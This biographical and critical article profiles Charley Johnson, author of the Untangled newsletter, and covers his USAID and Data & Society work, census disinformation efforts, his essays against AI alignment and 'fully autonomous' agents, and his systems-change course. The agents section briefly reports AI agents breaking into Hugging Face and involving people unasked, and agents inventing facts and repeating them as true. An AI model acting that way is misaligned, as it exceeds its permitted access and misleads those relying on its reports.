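# Charley Johnson, author of the Untangled newsletter

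## Education and institutional career to 2025

Charley Johnson writes *Untangled*, a newsletter and podcast about how technology and society shape each other, and he teaches and advises organisations on the same subject. Before going independent in October 2025, he worked at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which was then the US government's foreign aid agency, and later spent eight years at Data & Society, a nonprofit institute that studies the social effects of data, automation and AI. Most of what is public about those years comes from Johnson himself. Data & Society's profile of him shares whole phrases with the biography in his *Welcome to Untangled*, so their agreement is weak confirmation of either.

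Johnson calls his subject "sociotechnical". Chen and Metcalf (2026), in the Data & Society brief *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, define the term as viewing society and technology together as one coherent system. The bicycle is an example. Engineering alone does not explain which early designs survived. The Dutch scholar Wiebe Bijker found much of the explanation in social life, including disputes over who should ride and how, and above all in gender. Bicycles suddenly gave women far more freedom to travel, and some designers tried to limit that freedom by technical and moral means. Other designers had reckless young men in mind, and tried either to accommodate them or to rein them in.

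Researchers from the Tavistock Institute coined the term "socio-technical system" after studying a large British coal mine. After the Second World War, the mine's owner bought machinery that could shave off enormous faces of coal, but the expected gains in output per worker did not follow. The researchers watched and interviewed the miners. Under the old method, small, stable teams had each worked their own tunnel for pay by weight, which gave them quick feedback, pride and rivals to beat. The new machines needed many men at once and pooled their output into one anonymous figure. The researchers concluded that the owner would have to treat the machinery and the miners' social order as a single socio-technical system.

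Chen and Metcalf argue that if the two sides form one system, developers and regulators are responsible for what a technology does after its release, not only for whether it works. They also complain that the word is now used loosely, and that some technologists use it to dismiss problems they don't want to take responsibility for. Johnson is blunter, writing that there is "no such thing as a 'tech problem'" because every such problem is entangled in social systems structured by power and inequality. Taken literally, this goes further than Chen and Metcalf, who still treat some questions, such as whether the code runs, as purely technical.

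### Degrees and USAID

Johnson holds a bachelor's degree from the University of Washington and a master's in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School, according to a Data & Society profile. Neither that profile nor Johnson's own biography gives the year of either degree or the subject of the bachelor's.

At USAID he worked on the Center for Digital Development. Its task was to help USAID staff and implementing partners, the outside organisations through which the agency did much of its work, use digital technology sensibly. The centre gave technical assistance and built international alliances, according to BusinessGhana's *Christopher Burns Director, Center for Digital Development at USAID*. Its teams covered digital financial services, development informatics (data and software for aid programmes), digital inclusion and mapping.

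Johnson says he co-founded the centre and "ultimately led" it, and his institutional profiles also list both roles. He says he helped the team grow from 2 people to 55, developed its strategy, and designed alliances among several kinds of organisation. He is the only source for the staff numbers. The one alliance he names is the Digital Impact Alliance, a public-private partnership. Christopher Burns, who later ran the centre, was also an architect of the alliance at USAID, where he served as a technical lead on it.

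Johnson does not give dates for his time as director, but Burns held the post by 2017, so Johnson had left it by then. He may have left much earlier, because Burns had already spent a period as acting director of the digital development team. Johnson left Data & Society on 30 September 2025 and wrote in Untangled's *Big Announcement* that he had been there for eight years, so he arrived in about 2017. The date he joined USAID does not appear in any of these accounts.

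### The Disinformation Action Lab and the 2020 census

Data & Society already had a research programme on media manipulation when it set up the Disinformation Action Lab, a team meant to study the problem and test responses to it. The John S. and James L. Knight Foundation funded the lab as part of a $4.5 million round that went to eight organisations, according to Data & Society's announcement. Data & Society's *Disinformation Action Lab* page listed Johnson alongside danah boyd, the institute's founder.

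The Lab started with two pilot projects, described in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Data & Society Disinformation Action Lab*. The Data Integrity Project brought technology companies together with long-standing civic institutions targeted by disinformation. The partners analysed old search queries, advised civil society groups on spreading their messages through the platforms, and tried to make sense of the attackers' material. The other pilot dealt with "data voids", search terms that few people look up and that have little legitimate content, so manipulators can easily supply the results. The Lab recruited artists, comedians, developers and journalists to fill these gaps, partly with jokes.

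Both ideas proved useful for the census. The United States counts its population every ten years, and the count decides how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives. Buckner and Schwartz, two members of the Census Bureau's effort against rumours, write in their paper *Trust & Safety team* that the Bureau planned to take most answers for 2020 online or by phone, its first major change of method in nearly 230 years. This made the count an obvious target for rumours, because it depended on people trusting a website.

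Between 2018 and 2021 the Lab worked with the Bureau and with Census Counts, a coalition of civil society organisations, to monitor, analyse and respond to disinformation about the census. William Clyde Partin spoke for the team in *What Was Disinformation?*, an announcement of his talk at the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences. He said the partners wanted to prevent sustained campaigns from frightening people out of taking part or damaging the credibility of the census figures afterwards.

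Much of the Lab's effort went into equipping the coalition's members to act for themselves. Cristina López G., then a senior research analyst on the team, explained the approach in Data & Society's *Electionland Misinformation*, a public discussion recorded during the 2020 election campaign. The team first considered who stood to be hurt, asking whose participation a given story would suppress and which communities would lose most from an undercount. It then looked for ways to prepare those communities for the stories they were likely to meet.

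Orange (2019), who attended a census webinar presented mostly by Emma Margolin of Data & Society, recorded the advice in some detail in *Disinformation Memo*, a report to the state branches of the League of Women Voters. Margolin distinguished misinformation, which is merely inaccurate, from disinformation, which is deliberately false or misleading. She advised groups to start well before any rumour appeared. They should fill the data voids by putting all their census material online, with the words people search for in the titles, and by agreeing on their messages with partners. They should also "inoculate" their communities by explaining why somebody might want to spread falsehoods about the census, then giving the correct information, and fitting both to the stories most likely to catch on locally.

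Orange lists three tests for groups deciding whether to answer a spreading rumour: whether it had jumped from one platform to another, whether engagement had passed some threshold, such as four digits, and whether it had reached one of the community's "key amplifiers", influential people who could be friendly or hostile. A story that circulated mostly in private networks and drew little attention on social media was a low threat and often deserved no response. A medium threat, which might have little engagement but one alarming news article, called for an answer to the affected community only. Groups were to answer publicly, through social and traditional media, when a story had high engagement, key amplifiers and coverage from several news organisations. The restraint at the lower levels makes sense given the team's worry about amplification, since a prominent rebuttal can spread a rumour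 to people who had never heard it.

On the podcast Count on Your Census (2020), López G. explained how Data & Society tracked material from fringe blogs, the dark web and social media and put it in context. The hosts described such messages as hard to track or quantify. Coalition members also monitored them. The Census Counts webinar *Census Disinformation* taught participants to spot false claims, report them to both the platforms and the campaign, and choose effective wording for replies.

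The webinar's worked example was the "Home Affairs" hoax. In September 2019 a WhatsApp message warned that people posing as officials of the "Department of Home Affairs" were going door to door, claiming to check identity papers for the census, and committing crimes in the homes they visited. The United States has no such department. The warning spread to Facebook and Nextdoor, and local police forces shared it in good faith, which made it far more believable. It had therefore met Margolin's tests of spreading across platforms and being amplified. Buckner and Schwartz write that the Bureau published a correction, flagged posts to the technology companies, brought in fact-checkers, added the hoax's wording to its monitoring software, and asked civil society partners and the police to help correct the story locally.

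In Buckner and Schwartz's other main case, Congress passed its first pandemic relief package and a rumour spread that anyone who completed the census form would receive $1,200. If anything, the rumour might have raised participation, but they judged it dangerous because people could conclude that the Bureau was sharing their personal details with other agencies. Inquiries to the Bureau's rumour address rose by nearly 300 per cent. Buckner and Schwartz's paper covers the Bureau's own Trust & Safety team, founded in August 2019, and does not name Data & Society or Johnson. That team, not the Lab, reported more than 950 posts to technology companies.

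This work led the Lab's researchers to doubt the concept of disinformation. They found several "classic" disinformation attacks, but false information, deliberate or not, was not the main cause of the harms they had set out to prevent. Partin concluded that the concept was too limited to describe the threats to the census or to guide a response. López G. had been moving toward the same view in 2020. Disinformation is usually defined as a claim that is false, potentially harmful and spread with ill intent, but many of the stories she was watching used true elements stripped of their context. A fact-checker who asks only whether a statement is true will pass much of this material. During that year's election, for example, memes treated collecting other people's ballots, which is legal in many states, as if it were stuffing the ballot box.

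This finding is about concepts and does not show how many people answered the census who otherwise would not have. That effect would be very hard to isolate because the Bureau, the platforms and a large coalition were all working on the same rumours.

The Lab's census work won it the first Award for Excellence from the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, according to Data & Society. The centre, which studies misinformation, launched the award in February 2021 for outstanding work against "strategic misinformation". The centre's *CIP seeks nominations for 2021 'Award for Excellence'* (2021) lists the prize as $5,000, a plaque and an invitation to speak.

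The award went to the team, which also gets most of the traceable credit. Margolin presented the response method, López G. explained the harm-first approach and Partin drew the conclusions. Johnson led the Lab, so he presumably played a large part in setting its direction and maintaining the partnership, but these accounts contain no specific tool or finding attributed to him. They also don't include the dates he started and left the job.

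### The Public Technology Leadership Collaborative

In his next post at Data & Society, Johnson created and ran the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative (PTLC), a network in which government officials and researchers learn from one another, by his own account in Untangled's announcement of his departure. An earlier Data & Society staff page, *Charley Johnson*, gives his title as program director. These accounts do not give the network's launch date.

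Data & Society made the case for the network on an early version of its *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative* page. Governments buy, use and regulate technology in areas such as public benefits and workplace monitoring, and they do it badly when they mistake a social problem for a technical one. Academic researchers know a lot about how that goes wrong, but they seldom know the officials who make the decisions. The PTLC was meant to build those relationships before they were needed, and in a form that would outlast any one official or administration. Ten research centres joined at the start, including Georgetown's Beeck Center, Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab and the Center for an Informed Public, which had earlier honoured the census work.

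The network ran three kinds of meeting, according to *Community Manager, Public Technology Leadership Collaborative*, a Data & Society job advertisement from late 2024. A salon was a pair of private, guided discussions that started from a government office's question, such as how federal agencies might involve the public throughout the development of an AI system. Pop-ups were quicker conversations prompted by an event or new research, and might turn a report's findings into policy recommendations. Working groups were small and temporary, and either studied one question or wrote something all members could use, such as a tip-sheet for federal officials on buying AI systems responsibly.

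The PTLC had more than 375 members when that advertisement appeared, and the institute was hiring to extend it from federal to state and local government. Johnson put membership at more than 500 by the time he left. Data & Society's later *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative* page gives the same figure and mentions work with governors' offices, legislators and representatives of state attorneys general. These figures do not measure participation or whether members changed how they worked. The page quotes one official, Erie Meyer, formerly chief technologist at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who said that in more than ten years of government and regulatory work she had never had such access to leading researchers. Meyer also sits on the network's steering committee, so she is not an independent source.

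She and Johnson later made the case for this way of working in an academic journal. In *Troubling translation* (2025), Oduro, Marwick, Johnson and Meyer dispute the common advice that researchers should simply "translate" their findings for policymakers. Drawing on two case studies, they argue that sociotechnical research gets into AI policy through meaningful relationships, and that translation alone is not enough. The PTLC was founded on similar reasoning, and they have a stake in it. The article came out on 18 November 2025, about seven weeks after Johnson's last day, so Internet Policy Review's *Charley Johnson* page lists him as a former program director.

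### Posts held alongside

While he ran the PTLC, Johnson also held two part-time positions. He was a nonresident fellow with the Democracy + Tech Initiative at the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He was also an adjunct professor at George Washington University. The Atlantic Council's *Charley Johnson* profile lists both positions without start or end dates, and DFRLab's *Charley Johnson* page repeats the text word for word.

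The profile dates from between February 2021 and the end of September 2025. It mentions the University of Washington award, which did not exist before then, and describes Johnson as still leading the PTLC, which was no longer true after September 2025. He held both positions at some point in that period. It is unclear whether he kept either one afterward, and Data & Society's updated profile, which lists his roles there in the past tense, mentions neither. Johnson writes that he "sometimes" teaches at George Washington, but he does not name a course.

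## Untangled from 2021 to 2025

Johnson started *Untangled* in late 2021, about four years into his time at Data & Society. The first issue is undated, but his *Untangled* podcast notes from October 2022 date his second essay to 2021. Reletter's directory page for the newsletter also lists a late 2025 post titled "Untangled is 4 years old!"

On his welcome page Johnson calls the newsletter a personal project and says its opinions are his own, not Data & Society's. He repeated this in June 2024 when he interviewed Tamara Kneese, a colleague at the institute. But in November 2024 he used the newsletter to advertise a job on the network he ran there.

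In the first issue, Johnson wrote that he had spent a year reading everything he could about cryptocurrency. He wanted Untangled to become a community whose members would suggest topics and tell him when a post fell short. In *Untangled reached 4K subscribers* (2023), he said he wrote the newsletter because he enjoyed the process and it helped him clarify what he believed.

He planned to publish one long essay on the first Sunday of each month, followed a week or two later by an interview with an expert about one possible solution. Readers could send in questions for the interview. He later published more often, and in August 2024 he counted 51 issues over the previous year. Older essays go behind a paywall, but he offers free access to anyone who says they can't afford a subscription.

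Untangled had 560 subscribers in June 2022 and more than 4,000 a year later. Part of that rise came in October 2022, when Substack, which hosts the newsletter, featured it on its homepage and hundreds of people signed up within days. Johnson later wrote in Untangled's podcast notes that the total had reached 8,000 in mid-November 2024. In an autumn 2025 announcement in the newsletter, he put it at nearly 10,000, across 50 US states and 147 countries.

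These are all Johnson's own counts. He gives the total as "over 9,000" on his subscription page and 10,000 on a separate sign-up page. Both pages are undated, and the totals probably differ because he wrote them at different times. The counts don't separate paying subscribers from free ones or show how many subscribers read the newsletter.

### The first issue

In the first issue of Untangled, *Crypto is not decentralized*, Johnson examined decentralisation, the crypto industry's favourite promise. A blockchain is a database of transactions stored on many computers, so no single company holds the records. Johnson accepted that this design makes decentralisation possible. But people still write the software, run the computers, own the tokens and operate the exchanges where newcomers buy in, and any of these groups can be very small. For example, a network with thousands of computers may have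 only a few core developers.

His main example was the Ethereum blockchain. After a hack in 2016, its core developers chose a "hard fork", which he described as pressing the reset button on the network. By his account, only 4.5 per cent of holders voted on it, and those with more Ethereum had more voting power. He borrowed the law professor Angela Walch's idea of a "veil of decentralization" that hides what the key people do. He suggested asking who benefits from the ambiguity when a word is this hard to define.

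Walch gave a practical reason to care about the word "decentralized" in the interview that followed, Untangled's *Who were the humans doing things?*. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had said that a "sufficiently decentralized" project should count as a commodity, not a security, so this vague word can affect which rules apply to a project. As a remedy, Johnson wanted to discuss with her treating blockchain developers as fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act in others' interests.

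One reader commented under the essay that decentralisation is a matter of degree. The reader argued that Bitcoin and Ethereum may still spread power more widely than Facebook does, and that giving 4.5 per cent of Facebook's users a say over its news feed would be better than leaving it to Mark Zuckerberg. This is a good objection because Johnson had shown only that a decentralised database does not guarantee decentralised power. He claimed in his subtitle that technical decentralisation "only hides" power, but he did not make the comparison between crypto and the alternatives needed to support that.

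### "No such thing as a 'tech problem'"

Johnson later generalized this way of arguing into the claim that there is no such thing as a "tech problem". His premise is that technologies are not neutral. In Untangled's announcement of his short book on crypto, he writes that creators' values and beliefs shape their technologies and interact with the values of the surrounding society. What a tool does in practice therefore depends partly on who has money, status and authority.

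Someone who calls a bad result a tech problem will fix the tool and leave those social arrangements alone. The arrangements then keep producing similar results, while the fix makes it look as if something has changed. This is why Johnson thinks that ignoring power and inequality reproduces them. The label also influences which remedies people consider. He says that at USAID a "tech for good" mindset led people to define problems in ways that required technology, which helped spread both the technology and its makers' interests.

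In *How to see your system clearly*, Johnson (2025) applies the idea to hiring. In 2014 Amazon developed a recruitment algorithm, hoping to save effort and to avoid bias against women by removing markers of identity. It trained the algorithm on ten years of employment data from a male-dominated industry, and the algorithm gave men higher scores. Johnson writes that an engineer may see this as a statistical bias, while a man who did well under the old hiring practices may defend them as fair. He wants readers to examine those practices and the company culture, gender norms and ideas about merit behind the data.

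The guide came out on 13 April 2025 and is mostly for paying subscribers. Johnson asks readers to start with a recurring result and work out how people, technologies, organisations and cultural norms combine to produce it. They then map who is involved and who holds power, and get the main parties to agree on that map before deciding where to intervene. He warns that this is hard because each group sees only part of the system and some deny belonging to it. Other guides in the series cover the metaphors that hide power in AI, and ways to anticipate how different communities will use a technology or feel its effects.

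The Amazon case supports a moderate version of his claim. Removing identity markers did not remove gender from the results, because past hiring decisions were still in the data. But finding the bias required a statistical comparison, and a company that reformed its whole culture would still need to repair or scrap the algorithm.

Johnson also defines "system" too broadly, counting any attempt by people to deal with a problem or a need. By that definition, every problem automatically belongs to a social system, so no example could count against the claim. It also doesn't indicate how much of a particular failure is social and how much is technical. The claim works better as advice to look for causes outside the software than as a theory about what kinds of problems exist.

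### From crypto to AI

Johnson says in Untangled that he spent the "entire first year" on crypto, though his second issue was about Facebook. In it he described a loop in which leaks reveal problems, people call for transparency, and that transparency reveals more problems. He argued that transparency is not the same as accountability, and that people should ask how to improve the whole information ecosystem instead of how to fix Facebook. His suggestions included taxing targeted advertising to fund local news. In June 2022 he interviewed the researcher Alice Marwick about online harassment, according to Johnson's list in *Media & Tech*.

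AI became his main subject over the following winter. Johnson's list in *AI* begins with essays on classification in December 2022 and algorithmic bias in January 2023. In February 2023 he asked whether ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, would replace search engines. He wanted to know what makes a search system good, while most coverage was about whether Microsoft would take business from Google. Drawing on research into how people search, he argued that a chatbot could limit their ability to make sense of what they find. The issue became one of his most-read.

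Later that year he criticised the word "hallucination", the usual term for a chatbot's false statements, and the idea that language models have "emergent" properties. In August 2023 he suggested that training models on text generated by other models would make them collapse. In July 2024, in *Alternative AI futures, algorithmic reparations, and the (!) AI 'killer app'*, he cited a paper by Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, who found that such training amplifies bias and spreads it into the wider data supply. The paper gives some support to his concern about bias, but his hypothesis has been a poor forecast of where AI was heading, because the leading models have continued to improve quickly.

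### The argument against alignment

On 3 December 2023, Johnson published *'AI Alignment' isn't a problem — it's a myth* in Untangled. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values and intentions. His main source was Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, and he agreed with much of it. Christian warns that the labels in training data are only stand-ins for the truth, and that developers often assume, almost always wrongly, that a model will not change the reality it describes. Johnson objected to the book's story of researchers moving towards alignment in small steps.

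His objection came from the eight years he says he spent as a civil servant. USAID planned each programme with a "logical framework", a chart showing how inputs would lead to outputs and outputs would achieve the programme's purpose. Johnson thought this encouraged staff to believe that if they did one thing, another would reliably follow.

To explain the mistake, he used the Cynefin framework, developed by the management thinker Dave Snowden. It sorts situations by how causes relate to effects:

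- In a clear situation everyone agrees on the right answer, so people only need to recognise the type of problem and apply standard practice.
- In a complicated situation there are several good answers, and experts have to analyse the circumstances to choose one.
- In a complex situation nobody can know how the system will respond until somebody acts. People should run small "safe to fail" experiments, compare different perspectives, and expect the system to change as they test it.

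The framework also has a chaotic category, and a state of confusion in which people don't know what kind of situation they are in and fall back on their own preferences. Johnson argues that AI developers treat the world as clear or complicated when much of it is complex, so they expect experts to find a solution that could only emerge from repeated experiments involving many kinds of people. He concludes that alignment is a myth.

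Johnson makes a reasonable case in the essay that nobody can align an AI system once and then stop paying attention, because people change their behaviour in response to it. But he goes too far when he writes that "cause and effect" does not apply in such systems. Effects can be hard to predict and still have causes, and the experiments he recommends would be pointless if actions had no discoverable effects.

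He also treats how a model behaves and how society behaves as one question. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests and test how often it does, even if they can't predict how society will change once millions of people use it. His evidence supports the claim that alignment is unfinished and needs constant attention, but not the claim that it is a myth.

Power and inequality play a smaller part here than in the crypto essay. Most of the argument is about prediction. Johnson returned to that subject in September 2024 with an essay on the difference between risk and uncertainty, and did so much more often in 2025, when he turned to complex systems.

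### "Fully autonomous" agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Johnson published "There's no such thing as 'fully autonomous' agents" on 6 April 2025, according to his list in *Deep Dives*. In the subtitle, he warned readers not to "fully self-drive" themselves to an early grave. In January 2026, he wrote in *What Happens When Your Coworkers Are AI Agents* that large language models "don't really do anything on their own".

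Some supposedly autonomous machines do depend on people the audience never sees. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes a public demonstration in which a humanoid robot hugged a speaker at his request. An operator just out of sight controlled the robot's every movement with a virtual reality headset. Johnson's guest in January 2026, the journalist Evan Ratliff, had tried to run a company with AI agents as employees. The agents made things up, saved them to memory and later repeated them as fact.

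The evidence against the claim is now strong. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) takes as wary a view of such agents as Johnson does, but its title implies that people could build them, and it cites vehicles that already navigate without human input. Agents went further in 2026. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* discusses incidents from that year, including one in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incidents showed that an agent can make a plan, change it when something goes wrong, coordinate over time and involve real people without being asked.

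Johnson is right that agents don't act "on their own" if the phrase means that no human built them or gave them access to anything, but no machine meets that standard. If he means that agents need a person to direct each step, these incidents show that he is wrong. His concern about language is easier to defend. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* reports that accountability becomes harder to trace when AI systems act autonomously, and calling an agent "fully autonomous" can draw attention away from the company that chose to release it.

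### Interviews and books

Johnson's podcast guests have included several people with inside knowledge of the systems he criticises. In October 2022 he spoke to Brandon Silverman, co-founder of CrowdTangle, a tool that showed what was spreading on Facebook and led to fights inside the company over transparency. He reran the interview in August 2024, when Meta, Facebook's owner, shut the tool down. That November he interviewed the journalist Karen Hao about OpenAI and about Meta's use of shell companies when building data centres. Later that month he talked to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who, like Johnson, was more worried about predictive AI, which makes forecasts about people, than about generative AI.

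In December 2024 Johnson hosted Divya Siddarth, whose Collective Intelligence Project had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on "alignment assemblies", a form of public participation in AI development. A year earlier he had called alignment a myth, but he had also said that complex problems need many perspectives, which the assemblies were meant to provide.

Another guest, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, questioned the kind of criticism that Johnson often writes. Vinsel uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the industry's exaggerated claims and makes them sound frightening. In *Untangled*'s notes to the October 2025 episode, Johnson agreed that judging a technology can make it seem more powerful than it is and distract from the social systems around it. He admitted that he often fails to put curiosity before judgment.

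He also turned his essays into two short books. He published *AI Untangled* on 27 August 2023 as a "Tiny Book", and in mid-2024 he announced that a version was for sale on Amazon. Untangled's announcement describes the book as a collection of two years of essays meant to change how readers think about AI. Johnson wants them to stop seeing AI as neutral or objective, to think in terms of sociotechnical interventions instead of "AI solutions", and to imagine different futures by thinking backwards.

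*Crypto Untangled* began as a 60-page e-book in early 2024, soon after US regulators approved funds that hold Bitcoin directly. Johnson wrote it for people trying to understand crypto and for people in the industry willing to face its blind spots. Its essays, in three parts on power, beliefs and dynamics, cover subjects such as the belief in "trustless" systems, which are supposed to remove the need for trust between strangers, and "moral crumple zones", where a person takes the blame for a failure in an automated system they barely controlled. Johnson relaunched it as his "second book" after the US election of November 2024, when candidates with crypto backing had done well. He remained critical of the industry but did not think its future was settled.

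### Reception

The easiest praise to find is on Johnson's own subscription page, and he presumably chose it. The Gradient, a publication about AI, says the newsletter has "lots of gems", and David Robinson of Totally Human calls him an astute observer interested in remedies as well as causes. A third endorsement comes from the newsletter Super Cool & Hyper Critical, whose author, Aarn Wennekers, later started a leadership group with Johnson. Public reactions on Substack are modest for a list of this size, though people who read a newsletter by email often don't click anything. The essay on "hallucination" had 24 likes, the most of any AI essay he published up to April 2024, and the one on autonomous agents had nine.

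## Independent work since October 2025

Johnson left Data & Society on 30 September 2025 to work for himself. He told Untangled readers that he felt privileged to have worked there, but that writing the newsletter and teaching had become his passion and he wanted to do both for as long as he could.

Johnson planned to put more effort into his main course, *Systems Change for Tech & Society Leaders*, and to design tailored versions for organisations. From January 2026 he would run a two-hour live training every month on the ideas behind the course. He was also opening an advisory practice for a small number of companies, foundations and mission-driven organisations. Newsletter subscriptions would cost $9 a month or $90 a year, and annual subscribers would get one free training, which he valued at $250.

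Demand for the trainings is hard to judge. The event page for one of them, *Seeing Your System*, shows three attendees, although subscribers may have signed up another way. His free online events on similar subjects drew about 30 people each.

### The systems change course

Johnson was already teaching before he left the institute. At a free workshop called *How to see data as socially constructed*, he previewed a course titled "There is no such thing as a tech problem", his slogan from the newsletter. He later advertised a weekend run of the course under its present name, *Systems Change for Tech & Society Leaders*, on Maven, a platform for live online courses. The dates on the page are Saturday 19 and Sunday 20 July, which fits 2025. That was probably one of the first three cohorts, because he was enrolling the fourth and fifth when he announced his departure.

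Johnson aimed the course at funders, nonprofit leaders, and managers working on policy, products or partnerships. The July participants met for four hours each morning and came back nine days later for a question session. Each got a 100-page workbook, and by November Johnson was joking that it had become a 200-page "monstrosity". Each also got a private coaching session with him and his comments on a plan for changing their own system.

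Johnson later described the four modules as follows:

- **See your system clearly:** participants map the relationships, power, information flows and feedback loops that drive a system's behaviour, and look for their own blind spots.
- **Anticipate system shifts:** they learn to tell a real turning point from hype by looking at how people, power and technology affect one another.
- **Reframe and repurpose your system:** they practise bringing groups with different interests round to a common vision, and making technology serve it.
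- **Reconfigure and re-pattern your system:** they work on sharing out decisions, changing feedback loops and setting "enabling constraints", which are limits meant to encourage new behaviour.

In the July version, the last two modules covered how to change a system, first individually and then collectively. The newer wording draws more on the study of complex systems, which was becoming Johnson's main interest.

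The fifth cohort was due to start on 19 November 2025, and the sixth was open for enrolment in January 2026. Johnson opened the seventh in March, with 40 per cent off for people who signed up by the 27th. The full fee was $950. He has not said how many people were in each cohort, so the number of cohorts doesn't show how far the course grew.

He reported an average satisfaction score of 9 out of 10, without saying how many participants answered or what he asked them. People who choose and pay for a course are also more likely than most to enjoy it. The comments on the Maven page are warm, and a few are specific. Hays Witt said the course had given him more to consider in Driver's Seat Cooperative's strategy. None of the comments describes a system that changed as a result, though that would be much harder to show.

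Johnson also said Harvard had invited him to teach the course to 60 leaders of digital transformation. It is unclear whether that session took place.

### Complex systems

In his podcast notes of 9 November 2025, Johnson told readers that he was now writing much more in Untangled about complex systems, which respond to interventions in unpredictable ways. He argued that organisations know the world is uncertain but still write plans that assume they can control it. He had made a similar complaint about USAID's planning charts two years earlier.

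He trained formally in the subject with Dave Snowden at Snowden's consultancy, the Cynefin Company, and at the Santa Fe Institute, a complexity research centre. He had completed both courses when he wrote the Maven page, but he doesn't say how long either lasted.

Johnson thinks complexity thinking lacks a good theory of technology. The closest he has found is Brian Arthur's *The Nature of Technology*, which explains how technologies and economies develop together, but he wants an account that includes social systems and power. In his course, he tries to join complexity thinking and technology.

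Johnson mainly criticizes "if-then" plans, which assume that a given action will produce a predicted result. In *The Four Mindsets Keeping Your System Stuck*, the first workshop of his online community, he listed this way of thinking with three others: treating data and technology as neutral, believing that technology drives social change, and expecting innovation alone to solve complex problems.

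On Untangled's *Advisory Practice* page, Johnson says that foundations and civil society groups often feel pressed to write an AI strategy, and so begin with the technology. He asks them to describe the future they want first, then work backwards and consider whether AI would help or get in the way.

He took an example from a May 2026 interview with Bo Young Lee, chief executive of the education nonprofit AI4All. Lee described a foundation that had made three grants, each of at least a million dollars, for AI agents to coach low-income students who were the first in their families to attend college. But research had found that training a language model to avoid open racism could increase its hidden bias. A model shown the same content in standard English and in African American Vernacular English rated the writer of the second version as less intelligent. A coaching agent built on such a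 model might steer some of these students towards easier subjects without anyone noticing, though Lee did not report that this had happened.

Johnson blamed the foundation's starting point, which was existing AI. AI4All instead asks its trainees to pick a social problem first, then work out what part AI might play. Johnson turned this approach into a worksheet called "Imagining Otherwise", in which teams imagine several futures and decide what they are willing to stop doing.

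Snowden's own school warns against planning this way. The Cynefin Co calls picturing an end point and working backwards from it the traditional theory of change, and says it suits complex settings badly. In its comparison, a hillwalker heading for one peak stays alert, hears of a better one nearby and climbs that instead. Cognitive Edge (2021), an earlier name for Snowden's company, advised people to start by mapping where they are, because a long-term vision can make them miss faint signs of risk or opportunity.

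Johnson's partial answer is that his course also starts by mapping the present system, and that he wants people to revise their goals as they learn. But a backward plan still needs causal assumptions, because saying that one step must come before another is making an if-then claim in reverse order. His method helps people avoid choosing goals to fit the available technology, but it doesn't make the route to those goals more predictable.

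### The essay on funders

Johnson developed the argument with Michelle Shevin, who used to manage the Ford Foundation's fund for public interest technology. The two had already written about philanthropy and AI in *How Philanthropy Can Use the "AI Moment" to Build More Just Futures* (2025). On 17 February 2026, they published *Funders Must Rethink How to Lead Through Tech-Inflected Uncertainty* in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine. Shevin and Johnson (2026) argue that foundations work in unpredictable systems with tools made for predictable ones.

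A typical funder asks an applicant to define a problem, promise a result and later report on whether it happened. Shevin and Johnson trace this to three assumptions: that studying the parts of a system explains the whole, that a system works like a machine, and that only measurable things matter. They think generative AI makes things worse because it turns an uncertain situation into one neat answer.

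They want funders to pay for "relational infrastructure", meaning lasting connections among the people and organisations working on an issue. Grantees usually deal with a foundation one at a time and write reports that only its staff read. If they learned from one another instead, each would see more of the system and could adjust sooner. Funders would keep goals only to give a direction, and would look for signs of movement, such as new alliances or small practices that spread without help.

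The essay also asks funders to "translate" between groups, meaning to help people with different values coordinate without having to agree. Johnson and his co-authors had criticised that word three months earlier in *Troubling translation*, where it meant repackaging research for policymakers.

Shevin and Johnson make a good case for connecting grantees, and they admit that theories of change have their uses. Their argument is weaker on accountability. A new alliance may form without the grant having caused it, and it may not help the people the grant was meant to help. They propose replacing fixed targets with "right relationship", which they say is perhaps easier to feel than to understand. That would be little use to a foundation's board comparing two grantees who both felt they were doing well. Funders who prize relationships may also favour people they already know.

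### STEWARD and the hospital alert

In 2026, Johnson began teaching a framework called STEWARD for organisations deciding whether and how to use AI. The S stands for "See the System", according to the invitation to his workshop *Before you buy the tool, see the system*. Participants bring a possible use of AI and examine the organisation it would enter. They leave with a map, a vision statement and a decision to proceed, pause or decline. The T is probably "Trace", since he called another workshop *Trace What Must Remain Human & What Machines Do Well*. The meanings of the other letters are unclear.

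He had written about that second subject in February, in *What Must Remain Human?*. He argues that an organisation should first ask whether it wants the tool at all, given the environmental and labour costs and the chance of a serious error. If it does, it should then list the work that people must keep. In his view, people should lead any task that involves deciding "why, whether, or for whom". Machines can take narrow, repeatable tasks with clear measures of success, unless automating them would create new risks, blur responsibility or erode a skill.

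The organisation then decides who interprets the machine's output, who can overrule it and who answers for the result. Johnson suggests adding delays, because people learn to click "approve" when an interface rewards speed. The last step is to keep checking whether staff have stopped questioning the machine.

He uses Michigan's unemployment system to show why responsibility needs to be clear. Between 2013 and 2015, it falsely accused about 40,000 people of fraud, and the state often seized tax refunds or wages automatically. Nobody had settled who should check the accusations or where people could appeal.

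His best-known hospital example comes from an interview with the journalist Hilke Schellmann, which he wrote up in *The Age of Algorithmic Deference*. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was treating a woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter and refused to give her intravenous fluids, even after the charge nurse told him to. A doctor overheard them and ordered dopamine, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

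Johnson writes that the algorithm generated the order for fluids. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the algorithm raises an alert and the charge nurse then gives the order, following the hospital's protocol. Johnson also says that Hart "knew" the fluids would harm the patient, while the magazine reports only that Hart believed they could have caused a life-threatening complication.

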